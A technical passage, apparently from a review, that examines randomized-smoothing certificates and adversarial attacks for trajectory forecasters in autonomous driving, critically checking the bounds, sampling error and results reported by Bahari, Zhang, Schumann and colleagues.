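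$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(\Phi(R/\sigma)\big)-\frac R\sigma\Big)=\Phi(0)=\tfrac12 .$$

The median after the shift therefore cannot exceed that quantile. The same argument gives a lower bound, so the median-smoothed forecast $g_{\mathrm{med}}$ satisfies

$$q_{\Phi(-R/\sigma)}(x)\;\le\;g_{\mathrm{med}}(x+\delta)\;\le\;q_{\Phi(R/\sigma)}(x).$$

In the earlier pedestrian example, the third forecast is $4x_0-3x_{-1}$, which equals 2.0 m on the observed input. Noise with $\sigma=0.1$ m gives this forecast a standard deviation of $0.1\sqrt{4^2+3^2}=0.5$ m. In about one draw in 5,000, the noisy pedestrian steps backwards and ReLU changes the forecast, but this does not affect the quantiles used here. For $R=0.1$ m, the two quantiles lie one standard deviation from the median, at 1.5 and 2.5 m. These bounds are exact and match those from linear bound propagation for the same L2 radius.

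For a linear forecaster, the noise level has no effect on these bounds, because doubling $\sigma$ doubles the spread of the outputs but halves the number of standard deviations between the median and each bound. A higher noise level tightens the bounds only if the spread of the outputs grows proportionally less than the noise, as happens when the forecaster, or a filter in front of it, suppresses part of the noise.

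The method separately bounds each of the 24 coordinates in a 12-position forecast, which gives a rectangular box around each future position. The boxes give pure robustness for the smoothed forecaster, with a limit equal to the distance from the forecast to the farthest corner. A car can compute the boxes while driving.

### Bounds on the mean

Mean smoothing returns the average output instead. The theorem bounds probabilities, but a tiny change in probability can shift the average by any amount if rare outputs can be arbitrarily large. A bound on the mean therefore requires every output to lie between known limits $l$ and $u$.

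After rescaling the output to run from 0 to 1, its mean equals the probability that it exceeds a threshold $t$, averaged over all $t$ from 0 to 1. The theorem bounds each of these probabilities. Because $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)+R/\sigma)$ is a concave function of $p$, the average of the bounds is at most the bound at the average probability. This gives

$$g_{\mathrm{mean}}(x+\delta)\;\le\;l+(u-l)\,\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}\Big(\frac{g_{\mathrm{mean}}(x)-l}{u-l}\Big)+\frac R\sigma\Big),$$

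and a lower bound with a minus sign before $R/\sigma$.

In the example, suppose the outputs must lie between −10 and 10 m. With $R=\sigma=0.1$ m, a mean forecast of 2.0 m gives bounds of −5.4 and 7.9 m, compared with 1.5 and 2.5 m for the median. The mean bounds are wider because their formula uses only the mean and the allowed range, so they must hold even for a forecaster whose outputs jump between −10 and 10 m. The median bounds use the distribution of the outputs, which are close together here.

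Chiang and colleagues note that the mean bounds are loosest when the mean lies in the middle of the range. Slow and stationary pedestrians fall there when the forecaster's coordinates start at the pedestrian's current position.

### Clamping, denoising and modes

Bahari and colleagues pass each noisy copy of the track through a denoiser and then the base forecaster, and take the median or mean of each output coordinate across the copies.

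The limits for mean smoothing come from running the forecaster on the whole training set and recording the smallest and largest value of each output coordinate. A step called adaptive clamping then moves any later forecast outside this range to the nearest limit. Clamping makes the mean bounds valid, but it also cuts off a correct forecast for someone who moves farther than anyone in the training data. Median smoothing does not need clamping.

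#### The denoiser

Smoothing requires noise large enough to severely distort a walking track. A person walking at 1.3 m/s covers about 0.5 m between consecutive observed positions. With $\sigma=0.4$ m, the error in the difference between two positions has a standard deviation of 0.57 m, more than the movement itself. Cohen and colleagues dealt with this problem in image classifiers by training them on noisy images. Denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, leaves the base network unchanged and puts a denoiser in front of it.

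The guarantee still holds with a denoiser, even one that works badly, because the theorem applies to any function of the noisy input, including the denoiser and forecaster combined. A good denoiser brings the forecasts for different noisy copies closer together, so the quantiles that serve as bounds are also closer together. In the object detection tests of Chiang and colleagues, smoothing lowered average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 48.7% to 32.0% with a denoiser and to 9.5% without one.

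Carlini, Tramer and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model to denoise images. They certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points more than any earlier method. Bahari and colleagues built a small diffusion denoiser for tracks, with four convolutional and two linear layers. They trained it separately from the forecasters to predict the noise added to clean tracks. In use, it estimates from $\sigma$ how many denoising steps the track needs, then removes the noise over those steps.

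They compared it with three standard filters by measuring how much noise remained in the track. All values are in metres.

| Noise added | Diffusion denoiser | Wiener filter | Moving average | Fourth-order polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

The Wiener filter, a statistical method from the 1940s, comes within 2 cm of the diffusion model at every noise level.

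#### Several modes

For a forecaster that predicts $k$ paths, Bahari and colleagues treat the output as one list of $24k$ coordinates. They compute a median and bounds for each path, then select the path whose bounds guarantee the smallest final error. This selection requires the true future, as other best-of-$k$ scores do. The method also assumes that each output slot represents the same behaviour on every noisy copy of the input, because otherwise the median mixes different futures.

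The 2024 version selected the path earlier. For each noisy copy, it kept only the forecast closest to the true future, then took the median of the kept forecasts. The smoothed forecast therefore depended on the true future, which a car cannot know when it makes a forecast. The later version removes this flaw, and the reported half-width of the bounds for 20 modes rose from 0.51 to 0.64 m.

### Certified metrics

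Bahari and colleagues summarise the boxes with three new metrics. The final bound half-diameter (FBD) is half the diagonal of the box at the last step. If $L_x,U_x,L_y,U_y$ are its lower and upper limits, then

$$\mathrm{FBD}=\tfrac12\sqrt{(U_x-L_x)^2+(U_y-L_y)^2}.$$

They describe the FBD as the distance from the forecast to the farthest point of the box, but this is true only if the forecast lies at the centre. The median often lies off-centre, which puts the farthest corner farther away than the FBD.

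The Certified-FDE is the distance from the true final position to the farthest point of the box. It is a guaranteed worst case for the final displacement error (FDE), so a Certified-FDE of at most $s$ proves label robustness at the last step for a forecaster with one output. The Certified-FDE is at most the ordinary FDE plus the distance from the forecast to the farthest corner.

The third metric, the certified collision rate (Certified-Col), is the share of scenes where at least one neighbour's true position lies inside a box. The ordinary collision rate counts only scenes where the forecast itself collides with a neighbour's path.

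### Results on Trajnet++

Bahari and colleagues smoothed four forecasters and tested them on Trajnet++, a benchmark that combines the ETH, UCY and WildTrack crowd recordings. Three of the forecasters are neural networks. D-Pool summarises the relative positions and velocities of neighbours, AutoBot uses attention, and EqMotion guarantees that rotating or moving a scene rotates or moves the forecast in the same way. The fourth, Social-Force, is an older rule-based model.

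The perturbation radius was 0.1 m in the L2 norm, and the noise level ranged from 0.08 to 0.4 m. The median bounds are the 0.106 and 0.894 quantiles at the lowest noise level and the 0.401 and 0.599 quantiles at the highest.

Median smoothing gave considerably smaller bounds than mean smoothing, probably mainly because the formula for the mean bounds depends on the full range of forecasts in the training set. Bahari and colleagues suggest that forecasters react strongly to noise and that the resulting outliers shift the mean. But the example above has no outliers, and its mean bounds are still 13 times as wide as its median bounds.

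The table gives results for median smoothing with one forecast per input. Errors are in metres.

| Forecaster | FDE, base | FDE, smoothed | Certified-FDE | Collisions, smoothed | Certified-Col |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-Force | 1.25 | 1.26 | 2.27 | 8.0% | 46% |
| D-Pool | 1.14 | 1.23 | 2.00 | 9.0% | 49% |
| AutoBot | 1.14 | 1.17 | 2.05 | 9.3% | 53% |
| EqMotion | 1.12 | 1.14 | 2.07 | 10.6% | 57% |

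Smoothing reduces accuracy only slightly, raising the FDE by 1% to 6% at the lowest noise level. The guaranteed worst case, however, is 1.6 to 1.8 times the smoothed forecaster's ordinary error. Certified-Col is even further from the ordinary collision rate, but this gap reflects the size of the boxes more than actual collisions. In a related test, smoothed EqMotion had an FBD of 0.99 m. A square box with that FBD is 1.4 m wide, and in a crowd a box that wide often contains another person.

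EqMotion has the lowest FDE but D-Pool has the lowest Certified-FDE, so Bahari and colleagues conclude that the most accurate forecaster is not necessarily the most robust. However, they do not appear to have tested the two with equally disruptive noise. Smoothing raised EqMotion's error by only 2% but D-Pool's by 8%, which is above the 6% maximum they report for the lowest noise level. When there is enough noise to raise EqMotion's FDE to 1.2 m, its FBD is 0.78 m. Its Certified-FDE should then be at most about 1.98 m, slightly below D-Pool's, so the ranking depends on the noise level.

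#### Bound width and accuracy

For EqMotion, Bahari and colleagues compared the FBD with and without the denoiser at equal accuracy.

| | FDE 1.2 m | FDE 1.3 m | FDE 1.4 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBD without denoiser | 1.20 m | 0.96 m | 0.80 m |
| FBD with denoiser | 0.78 m | 0.65 m | 0.57 m |

The denoiser narrows the bounds by about a third. With the denoiser, raising the noise level enough to reduce the FBD by 0.21 m also increases the FDE by 0.20 m, from 1.2 to 1.4 m, so the guaranteed worst case hardly improves.

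These figures do not show that a diffusion model is better than a simple filter. In the 2024 version, Bahari and colleagues used a Wiener filter and reported the same six values to two decimals. In the table of certified metrics, the results for D-Pool, AutoBot and EqMotion are also identical in both versions. Either the choice of denoiser makes almost no difference to the bounds, or Bahari and colleagues carried over the old results.

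#### Twenty modes

With 20 forecasts per input, smoothed EqMotion had an FDE of 0.39 m, an FBD of 0.64 m and a Certified-FDE of 1.38 m. With one forecast, the values were 1.13, 0.99 and 2.07 m. Bahari and colleagues say the bounds are narrower with 20 forecasts because each mode concentrates on one behaviour.

The three values for 20 modes are hard to reconcile. If the forecast lay near the centre of its box, the Certified-FDE could be at most about $0.39+0.64=1.03$ m. The reported 1.38 m would require forecasts far off-centre, and the values for one mode give no sign of that. More likely, the FDE comes from the path closest to the truth and the Certified-FDE from the path with the best guarantee. The FDE of 0.39 m also appears in the 2024 version, which selected the closest path.

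### Sampling error in the bounds

The median bounds are exact quantiles of the output under noise, but a program can only estimate these quantiles from samples. Bahari and colleagues' published algorithm takes the bounds directly from 100 sampled forecasts. The code printed in the 2024 version of their paper does the same with a standard library quantile function. Neither allows for sampling error, and the paper states no confidence level.

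With $R=0.1$ m and $\sigma=0.08$ m, the upper bound is the 0.894 quantile. The natural estimate from 100 outputs is about the 90th smallest. It reaches the true quantile only if at most 89 outputs fall below that quantile, which has a probability of 49%. The estimated bound is therefore lower than the one the theorem guarantees about half the time.

Chiang and colleagues had already solved this problem by choosing a more extreme output. The $k$-th smallest of $n$ outputs is at least as large as the $p$-quantile with probability

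$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom ni p^i(1-p)^{n-i}.$$

For 100 outputs and $p=0.894$, this is 99.88% for the 98th value and 99.98% for the 99th. A confidence level of 99.9% for this one bound therefore requires the 99th value instead of the 90th. (In the formula that Chiang and colleagues print, the sum runs from 1 to $k$, which would wrongly select the 98th value.)

A complete forecast needs 48 bounds, two for each of 24 coordinates. To keep the overall probability of a failure below 0.1%, the program can allow each bound a 48th of that probability. The table shows which of 100 sorted outputs it must then use for the upper bounds. The numbers in brackets show how much wider the bounds become on average if the outputs have a Gaussian distribution.

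| Noise level | Quantile | No correction | 99.9% for one bound | 99.9% for all 48 bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 m | 0.894 | 90th | 99th (1.7 times) | 100th (2.0 times) |
| 0.20 m | 0.691 | 70th | 84th (1.9 times) | 88th (2.3 times) |
| 0.40 m | 0.599 | 60th | 76th (2.8 times) | 80th (3.3 times) |

The correction matters most at high noise levels, where the published bounds are tightest. Bahari and colleagues obtained an FBD of 0.72 m for EqMotion at $\sigma=0.28$ m. The FBD of 0.78 m therefore probably comes from a slightly lower noise level, and the FBD of 0.57 m from one near 0.4 m. With the correction for a single bound, both FBDs would be about 1.6 m. At 100 samples, extra noise would then reduce accuracy without tightening the bounds.

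Drawing more samples removes most of the widening. At $\sigma=0.08$ m, the correction for one bound widens that bound by about 15% with 1,000 samples and about 4% with 10,000. Chiang and colleagues used 2,000 samples per image for a confidence level of 99.999%. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 to certify an image but showed that 100 were enough for a prediction. A forecaster could likewise use a large sample to test its bounds on recorded cases and a small one for each forecast on the road.

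Mean smoothing also needs a correction for sampling error. If the outputs lie between −10 and 10 m, 100 samples give an error of at most 3.7 m in one direction with 99.9% confidence, according to Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of a sampled average. Methods that also use the measured spread of the outputs can give a tighter bound.

#### Random error in the forecast itself

The theorem bounds the exact median, but a car would use the median of 100 random runs, which can be higher or lower. With 99.9% confidence, this sampled median does not exceed the true 0.66 quantile. Chiang and colleagues prove their bounds for any quantile, so they also apply to the 0.66 quantile. At $\sigma=0.08$ m, bounding it instead of the median raises the quantile needed for the upper bound from 0.894 to about 0.95. Even the largest of 100 outputs reaches that quantile with a probability of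 only 99.3%, so 99.9% confidence requires at least 140 samples.

The published bounds may still contain the forecast in nearly all cases, because they are meant to cover the worst possible forecaster with the observed output distribution, and a trained network is unlikely to be that bad. When Chiang and colleagues attacked their smoothed detector within the certified radius, the share of objects it found fell by only 1.1%, which they took as a sign that their bounds were quite loose. But the forecasting bounds are only estimates and can't serve as certificates, because they aren't corrected for sampling error.

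### Tests under attack and noise

On a subset of Trajnet++, Bahari and colleagues attacked the base version of EqMotion with PGD, limiting the perturbation to an L2 norm of 0.1 m. The attack raised its FDE from 1.12 to 1.73 m. For the smoothed version, the computed worst-case FDE was 1.87 m.

The attack gives a lower bound of 1.73 m on the base forecaster's worst-case error, while the guarantee gives an upper bound of 1.87 m on the smoothed forecaster's. The comparison shows that a guarantee can come close to the error a real attack causes, but not that smoothing reduces the worst-case error. The 1.87 m also includes no allowance for sampling error, and would probably exceed 2 m with the corrections in the table above.

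Bahari and colleagues also show individual scenes in which they attacked both the base and smoothed forecasters. In one, the attack moved the base forecast by more than 2 m, while the smoothed forecast stayed inside its box. The same happened when they replaced the hand-labelled tracks with the output of a real detection and tracking system on nuScenes, a set of driving recordings.

The bounds of Bahari and colleagues hold for any distribution of input noise within the radius $R$. This is an advantage over TrajPAC, whose guarantee depends on how it samples the perturbed tracks. The bounds do not cover all Gaussian errors, because no radius contains them all. Bahari and colleagues state the limit to $R$ in their paper, but in their conference slides they write that the bounds hold "under any input noise distribution".

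#### Errors in neighbours' tracks

Most of these tests perturbed only the pedestrian's own track. When Bahari and colleagues also perturbed the neighbours' tracks, EqMotion's FBD rose from 0.99 to 1.21 m at the same FDE of 1.13 m.

Including neighbours also changes what the radius means, because the theorem limits the Euclidean norm of the whole perturbation. A radius of 0.1 m allows every coordinate to be off by 2.4 cm at once if it covers one track with 18 coordinates, but by only 7 mm if it covers a pedestrian and ten neighbours. Allowing each of the eleven tracks its own error of 0.1 m requires a joint radius of 0.33 m. At $\sigma=0.08$ m, the upper bound would then be the 0.99998 quantile, which 100 samples cannot estimate.

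#### Running time and robot navigation

EqMotion takes 0.07 seconds to make one forecast on a consumer graphics card. The smoothed version with 100 noisy copies takes 0.10 seconds because the card processes the copies in parallel. This is fast enough for many uses in a moving vehicle.

Bahari and colleagues also tested the denoiser in a simulated crowd, where a robot had to reach a goal without hitting anyone. They trained the robot to imitate an expert on 5,000 simulated runs. Noise of 0.2 m in the observed positions raised its collision rate from 13.1% to 21.0%, and adding the denoiser lowered it to 15.1%. The test did not use the certified bounds, so this benefit comes from cleaner input and is not guaranteed.

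## TrajRS: a certified radius for staying within an error limit

TrajRS fixes a limit $s$ on the forecast error and computes a perturbation radius within which at least half of the noisy runs stay inside that limit. Whether a run stays inside the limit is a yes-or-no question, so the smoothing theorem for classifiers applies directly. Bahari and colleagues instead fix the radius and compute how far the smoothed forecast can move.

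### From an error limit to a radius

Call a run of the base forecaster on a noisy copy of the track safe if its error is at most $s$, and let $p$ be the probability of a safe run. By the theorem of Cohen and colleagues, which also holds for forecasters with random outputs, safe runs remain the majority after any change of L2 length below $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. The program cannot compute $p$ exactly, so it counts the safe runs among $n$ noisy copies and calculates a lower confidence bound $\underline p$. The certified radius is

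$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline p).$$

If $\underline p$ is at most one half, the answer is "cannot certify".

In the earlier example of a pedestrian who speeds up, the forecast has an ADE of $2.1-3x_0+2x_{-1}$, or 0.6 m on the observed track. Noise with $\sigma=0.1$ m gives this error a standard deviation of 0.36 m. With a limit of 1 m, the error stays within the limit in about 86.6% of noisy runs, and the radius is 0.111 m. The base forecaster's error reaches 1 m at this same distance, because the bound is exact when the error is linear in the input. With 10,000 samples and $\alpha=0.001$, the lower bound on $p$ is about 85.6%, which reduces the radius to 0.106 m.

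The radius, which Zhang and colleagues call theoretically exact, is exact only for the worst possible forecaster with the same $p$. A particular forecaster may stay within the error limit well beyond that radius.

### The best forecast and all forecasts

TrajRS certifies both the weaker and the strict form of label robustness. For the weaker form, "robustness for the optimal prediction", the forecaster makes $k$ forecasts for each noisy copy, and the run is safe if the best forecast is within the limit. The strict form, "robustness for all possible predictions", requires every forecast to be within the limit.

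No finite sample can show that every possible forecast is safe, so the program uses nested sampling to test a weaker condition. It draws $n$ noisy copies of the track and makes $n_p$ forecasts for each copy. It then uses the number of forecasts within $s$ to compute a lower confidence bound on each copy's share of safe forecasts. A copy passes if this bound is at least 99%. The program converts the number of passing copies into a radius as before.

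With $n_p=1{,}000$ and $\alpha=0.001$, a copy passes only if at most one of its forecasts exceeds the limit. With fewer than 688 forecasts per copy, no copy could pass. A copy may pass by luck with a probability of at most 0.1%, which lowers the guaranteed share of safe copies only from 50% to 49.95%. The 99% threshold matters more, since a forecaster could exceed the limit in up to 1% of its runs on every copy and still receive a certificate.

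The program also returns a path, which it chooses by pooling the forecasts for all noisy copies and picking a medoid, the path with the smallest total distance to the others in its group. For the all-forecasts property, the whole pool is one group. For the best-of-$k$ property, the program divides the pool into $k$ groups and returns the medoid closest to the true future. Unlike an average, a medoid is always a path that the forecaster produced. The program withholds the certificate if the returned path has an error above $s$ on the recorded track.

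### Accuracy after smoothing

Zhang and colleagues tested the best-of-20 property on the four forecasters from the TrajPAC experiments: Trajectron++, AgentFormer, MID and MemoNet. They used 500 random cases from ETH/UCY and the Stanford Drone Dataset, with 10,000 noisy copies per case and $\alpha=0.001$. The table gives the best-of-20 ADE on ETH/UCY in metres.

| Noise level | Trajectron++ | AgentFormer | MID | MemoNet |
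|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base forecaster) | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 m | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 0.4 m | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| 0.7 m | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 1.0 m | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that smoothing does not severely reduce accuracy. That holds for Trajectron++ and MID, but MemoNet's error nearly triples at the highest noise level.

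Surprisingly, some errors fall. Trajectron++ improves from 0.29 to 0.26 m at $\sigma=1$ m, even though the noise is larger than the distance a pedestrian walks between two observations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clustering removes stray forecasts. Clustering also helps because twenty medoids from a pool of 200,000 paths cover the range of possible futures more evenly than twenty random draws, which tends to lower best-of-20 error. Clustering the base forecaster's outputs without input noise would show how much of the gain comes from this step.

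Error did not rise steadily with noise in the Stanford results either. MID's error rose from 5.87 pixels to 8.56 at $\sigma=1$ pixel, then fell to 5.94 at $\sigma=10$. MemoNet's error rose from 5.58 pixels to between 5.97 and 6.75.

### Certified safety rates

The certified safety rate (CSR) at radius $r$ is the share of test cases in which the returned path is within the limit and the certified radius is at least $r$. For $M$ cases with certified radii $R_i$ and errors $D_i$,

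$$\mathrm{CSR}(r)=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb 1[R_i\ge r]\;\mathbb 1[D_i\le s].$$

Zhang and colleagues set $s$ to 2 m on ETH/UCY and 50 pixels on the Stanford data. In their plots, the CSR declines gradually as the radius grows and then drops sharply. More noise moves the drop to a larger radius but lowers the CSR slightly at small radii.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked the base forecasters with PGD. The share of cases that survive an attack is an upper limit on the base forecaster's true robustness rate, and the smoothed forecasters' CSR stayed above that limit until the sharp drop. They take this as evidence that smoothing improves robustness, but the two rates use different criteria for failure. A base forecaster fails if the attack pushes its error above 2 m, whereas a smoothed one keeps its certificate even if the same attack makes almost half of its noisy runs unsafe.

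A limit of 2 m is also generous, at seven to ten times the base forecasters' average error. If a forecaster predicts that a pedestrian will stand still and the pedestrian walks straight ahead, the ADE over 12 steps is 2.6 seconds times the walking speed. At a limit of 2 m, this forecast counts as safe for anyone walking slower than 0.77 m/s.

### The ceiling on certified radii

The sharp drop in the CSR comes from the number of samples. Even if all $n$ runs are safe, the lower confidence bound on $p$ is only $\alpha^{1/n}$, so no radius can exceed

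$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big).$$

With $\alpha=0.001$, the ceiling is $2.46\,\sigma$ for 1,000 samples and $3.20\,\sigma$ for 10,000. In the ETH/UCY tests, it therefore rises from 0.32 m at $\sigma=0.1$ m to 3.2 m at $\sigma=1$ m. Drawing more samples raises the ceiling slowly: Cohen and colleagues estimate that a radius of $4\sigma$ takes roughly 100,000 samples, and the formula gives about 218,000.

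This ceiling determines many of the results for all possible forecasts. Zhang and colleagues tested that property on one pedestrian from the Hotel scene of ETH/UCY, with $\sigma=0.3$ m, 1,000 noisy copies and 1,000 forecasts per copy. The table gives the certified radius in metres for each error limit.

| Forecaster | s = 2 m | s = 3 m | s = 4 m | s = 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
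| MID | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| AgentFormer | none | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| MemoNet | none | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

The ceiling for these settings is 0.74 m. The small difference from 0.73 probably means the program used a two-sided confidence interval, which puts 0.0005 in each tail and lowers the ceiling to $2.43\,\sigma$. The same factor explains why the radius for MID on a Stanford track with $\sigma=3$ pixels stayed at 7.29 pixels for limits of 60 and 70, after rising from 4.39 at a limit of 40 to 6.60 at 50.

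Every 0.73 in the table therefore means that all 1,000 noisy copies passed. It does not show that Trajectron++ and MID are equally robust, or that a looser limit makes no difference to them. AgentFormer's 0.70 m at a limit of 5 m corresponds to 999 copies passing, one fewer than at the maximum radius of 0.73 m.

AgentFormer and MemoNet get useful radii only at error limits that are too loose for traffic. At a limit of 4 m, a forecast that a pedestrian will stand still counts as safe for anyone walking at up to 1.5 m/s, which includes most pedestrians. Zhang and colleagues introduce TrajRS with the example of a car that wrongly predicts that a pedestrian will not cross the road. A certificate at 4 m would not rule out that mistake. They acknowledge that small limits are hard to certify because the forecasts spread over several possible futures.

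### What happens at the perturbed track

The certificate guarantees that at least half of the noisy runs are safe at any perturbed track within the radius. The other half may be unsafe. A stricter requirement gives a smaller radius, according to a general formula that Miri Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *RS-Reg*, derived for regression. To guarantee that a share $P$ of the noisy runs stays valid, the radius is

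$$R_P=\sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(\underline p)-\Phi^{-1}(P)\big).$$

TrajRS is the case $P=\tfrac12$. For the results at the ceiling, the formula gives a radius of 0.34 m instead of 0.73 m when guaranteeing that 90% of the noisy copies pass, and 0.03 m when guaranteeing 99%.

The certificate also does not cover the path that the program returns. The smoothed function in the theorem outputs only 1 or 0, depending on whether most runs are safe. The program checks the returned path on the recorded track, but on a perturbed track it would pick a new medoid, which may be unsafe.

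Suppose the limit is 2 m and the pedestrian walks in a straight line. At some perturbed track, 26% of the noisy runs forecast a path 2 m to the left of the true one, 25% forecast a path 2 m to the right, and 49% forecast a path 4 m ahead. The certificate is correct because 51% of the runs are within the 2 m limit. But the medoid is a path 4 m ahead, which exceeds the limit, because its average distance to the pooled forecasts is 2.3 m, compared with 3.2 m for a path on either side.

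*RS-Reg* also treats the two guarantees separately. Miri Rekavandi and colleagues first certify that noisy runs stay valid, but they need further assumptions, such as bounded outputs, to certify the average of those runs.

Choosing the path differently would close much of this gap. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs. If a ball of radius $\rho$ around the original output contains more than half of the outputs at every perturbed input, the centre moves by at most $2\rho$. Because finding this centre can be hard, the paper's program instead picks the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others, which raises the limit to $3\rho$.

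The same argument works for TrajRS. If more than half of the forecasts at a perturbed track lie within $s$ of the true future, each of these is within $2s$ of the others, so the smallest median distance is at most $2s$. A ball of radius $2s$ around the chosen path contains at least half of the forecasts, including at least one within $s$ of the truth, so the chosen path has an error of at most $3s$, apart from an allowance for sampling error. In the example, this rule picks a path on the left or right, with an error of 2 m. To ensure that more than half of all forecasts are safe, the program could certify that 51% of the noisy copies pass, which would shorten the radius by less than 1 cm at $\sigma=0.3$ m.

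### Use on recorded cases

Like any check of label robustness, both certificates require the true future, so a car could compute the smoothed forecaster's 20 medoids while driving, but not the certified radius. Center smoothing does not need the true future because it measures the change from the original output. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) also certifies a region for the returned prediction without it.

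The certificates take a lot of computation, even offline. A best-of-20 certificate takes 200,000 forecasts per case, and one for all possible forecasts takes a million. At the speed Zhang and colleagues measured for MID in the TrajPAC tests, 500 best-of-20 certificates at one noise level would take more than a year. They presumably used faster hardware or a faster version of MID for TrajRS, but they report no running times. A car would also have to use a much smaller pool of forecasts than the one used for the accuracy results.

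### Several people in a scene

The definitions in the TrajRS paper allow the track of the pedestrian and of each neighbour to change by up to $r$ in the L2 norm. The theorem limits the joint change, as it does for median smoothing, so a certified radius $R$ guarantees only

$$r=\frac{R}{\sqrt{N+1}}$$

for each person. With ten neighbours, 0.73 m becomes 0.22 m per track. Zhang and colleagues do not make this conversion, so their published radii apply to the whole scene.

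Even the smaller figure leaves room for ordinary sensor noise. Eleven tracks of eight positions have 176 coordinates, so a joint radius of 0.73 m covers a 5.5 cm error in all of them at once. In the noise model of Salehi and colleagues, the standard deviation reaches 5.5 cm for a pedestrian 55 m away.

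## Smoothing tested against physically feasible attacks

The guarantees from median smoothing and TrajRS cover every input change up to a certain size, including changes that produce tracks no vehicle could drive. A driver trying to mislead a forecaster can only produce drivable tracks. In March 2026, Schumann and colleagues measured how much smoothing helps against such a driver. They computed no certificate, so their results apply only to the attacks they tested and do not bound the error a better attack could cause.

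### Attacks that a car can drive

*On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) limited the speed and acceleration of the misleading track so that a real car could follow it. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) changed the vehicle's control inputs instead of its positions and used a motion model to compute the resulting track. The March 2026 tests use a refined version of this attack from *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, 2025).

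The control inputs are the acceleration $a$ and the curvature $\kappa$, which is one divided by the turning radius and represents steering. In the motion model, a vehicle has a speed $v$ and a heading $\theta$. Over a time step of length $\Delta t$, the speed changes by $a\,\Delta t$ and the heading by $v\kappa\,\Delta t$. With the new speed $v'$ and the new heading $\theta'$, the vehicle then moves by

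$$\Delta t\;v'\,(\cos\theta',\ \sin\theta').$$

The attack program inverts this model to recover the controls from the recorded positions. It then changes the controls slightly, computes the new track, runs the forecaster and uses the gradient of the forecast error to choose the next change. The 2025 version repeats this 100 times. Each acceleration can change by at most 2 m/s² and each curvature by at most 0.05 per metre. To keep the track close to the recorded one, the program adds a penalty of $-\ln(d_{\max}-d)$ for a position displaced by $d$, which grows without limit as $d$ approaches the displacement limit $d_{\max}$.

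The program also changes the vehicle's future path, keeping it close to the recorded one. Without this step, an altered approach to a junction could make the recorded left turn impossible, and a correct forecast that the vehicle will not turn would count as an error.

The 2025 tests show how much these restrictions matter. The attacks targeted Trajectron++ on L-GAP, a dataset of left turns from a driving simulator, with a displacement limit of 0.9 m.

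| Attack | ADE (m) | Mean acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.115 | 0.5 |
| On positions | 4.045 | 53.4 |
| On positions, with limits on motion taken from the data | 3.073 | 49.4 |
| On controls | 1.030 | 1.7 |
| On controls, with a constrained future path | 0.250 | 0.9 |

An acceleration of 53 m/s² is more than five times that of gravity. The limits taken from the data barely helped, probably because L-GAP includes some collisions with extreme accelerations. Most of the error from the position attacks therefore depends on tracks that no car could drive.

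### Two ways of adding noise

Schumann and colleagues smoothed the forecasters in two ways. Position noise adds an independent Gaussian error to each observed position. Control noise adds such errors to the accelerations and curvatures, and the motion model then computes a track from the noisy controls and the exact starting position and speed.

To make the two comparable, they chose the control noise so that it shifts positions by about as much as the position noise does. An acceleration error at one step moves the last position by $\Delta t^2$ times the number of steps that remain. For $H$ steps with independent errors of standard deviation $\sigma_a$, the variance at the last position is roughly $\sigma_a^2\Delta t^4H^3/3$. Setting this equal to $\sigma^2$ gives

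$$\sigma_a=\frac{\sqrt3\,\sigma}{\sqrt{H^3}\,\Delta t^2}.$$

For 10 positions at intervals of 0.1 seconds, position noise of 0.25 m corresponds to acceleration noise of about 1.4 m/s². The two match only at the last position, because the effect of acceleration noise builds up along the track.

Position noise of 0.25 m causes an error of about 3.5 m/s in the speed calculated from two neighbouring positions, while the matching control noise causes a speed error of only about 0.4 m/s at the end of the track. Schumann and colleagues therefore expected control noise to disturb forecasters less.

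### Design of the tests

The tests used Trajectron++ and ADAPT, a forecaster for scenes with several road users. In the L-GAP scenes, the attacker turns left across the path of an oncoming car. In rounD, a set of drone recordings of German roundabouts, the attacker enters the roundabout in front of a car already on it. Because L-GAP is small, Schumann and colleagues added nuScenes recordings to its training data.

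The researchers used displacement limits and noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 m, and averaged the forecasts from 20 noisy runs. On rounD, they also trained forecasters on noisy tracks, using a new noisy copy of each track in every pass through the data, which adds almost no computation to training.

### Errors under attack

The tables show the ADE in metres at a noise level of 0.25 m. "Clean" means without an attack, and the other column headings give the displacement limit. The first table is for rounD.

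| Noise | Trajectron++: clean | 0.25 m | 1 m | ADAPT: clean | 0.25 m | 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.116 | 4.989 | 6.335 | 0.537 | 0.655 | 0.747 |
| Position, testing only | 0.341 | 1.405 | 2.708 | 1.504 | 1.582 | 1.644 |
| Control, testing only | 0.533 | 2.822 | 4.880 | 0.494 | 0.541 | 0.569 |
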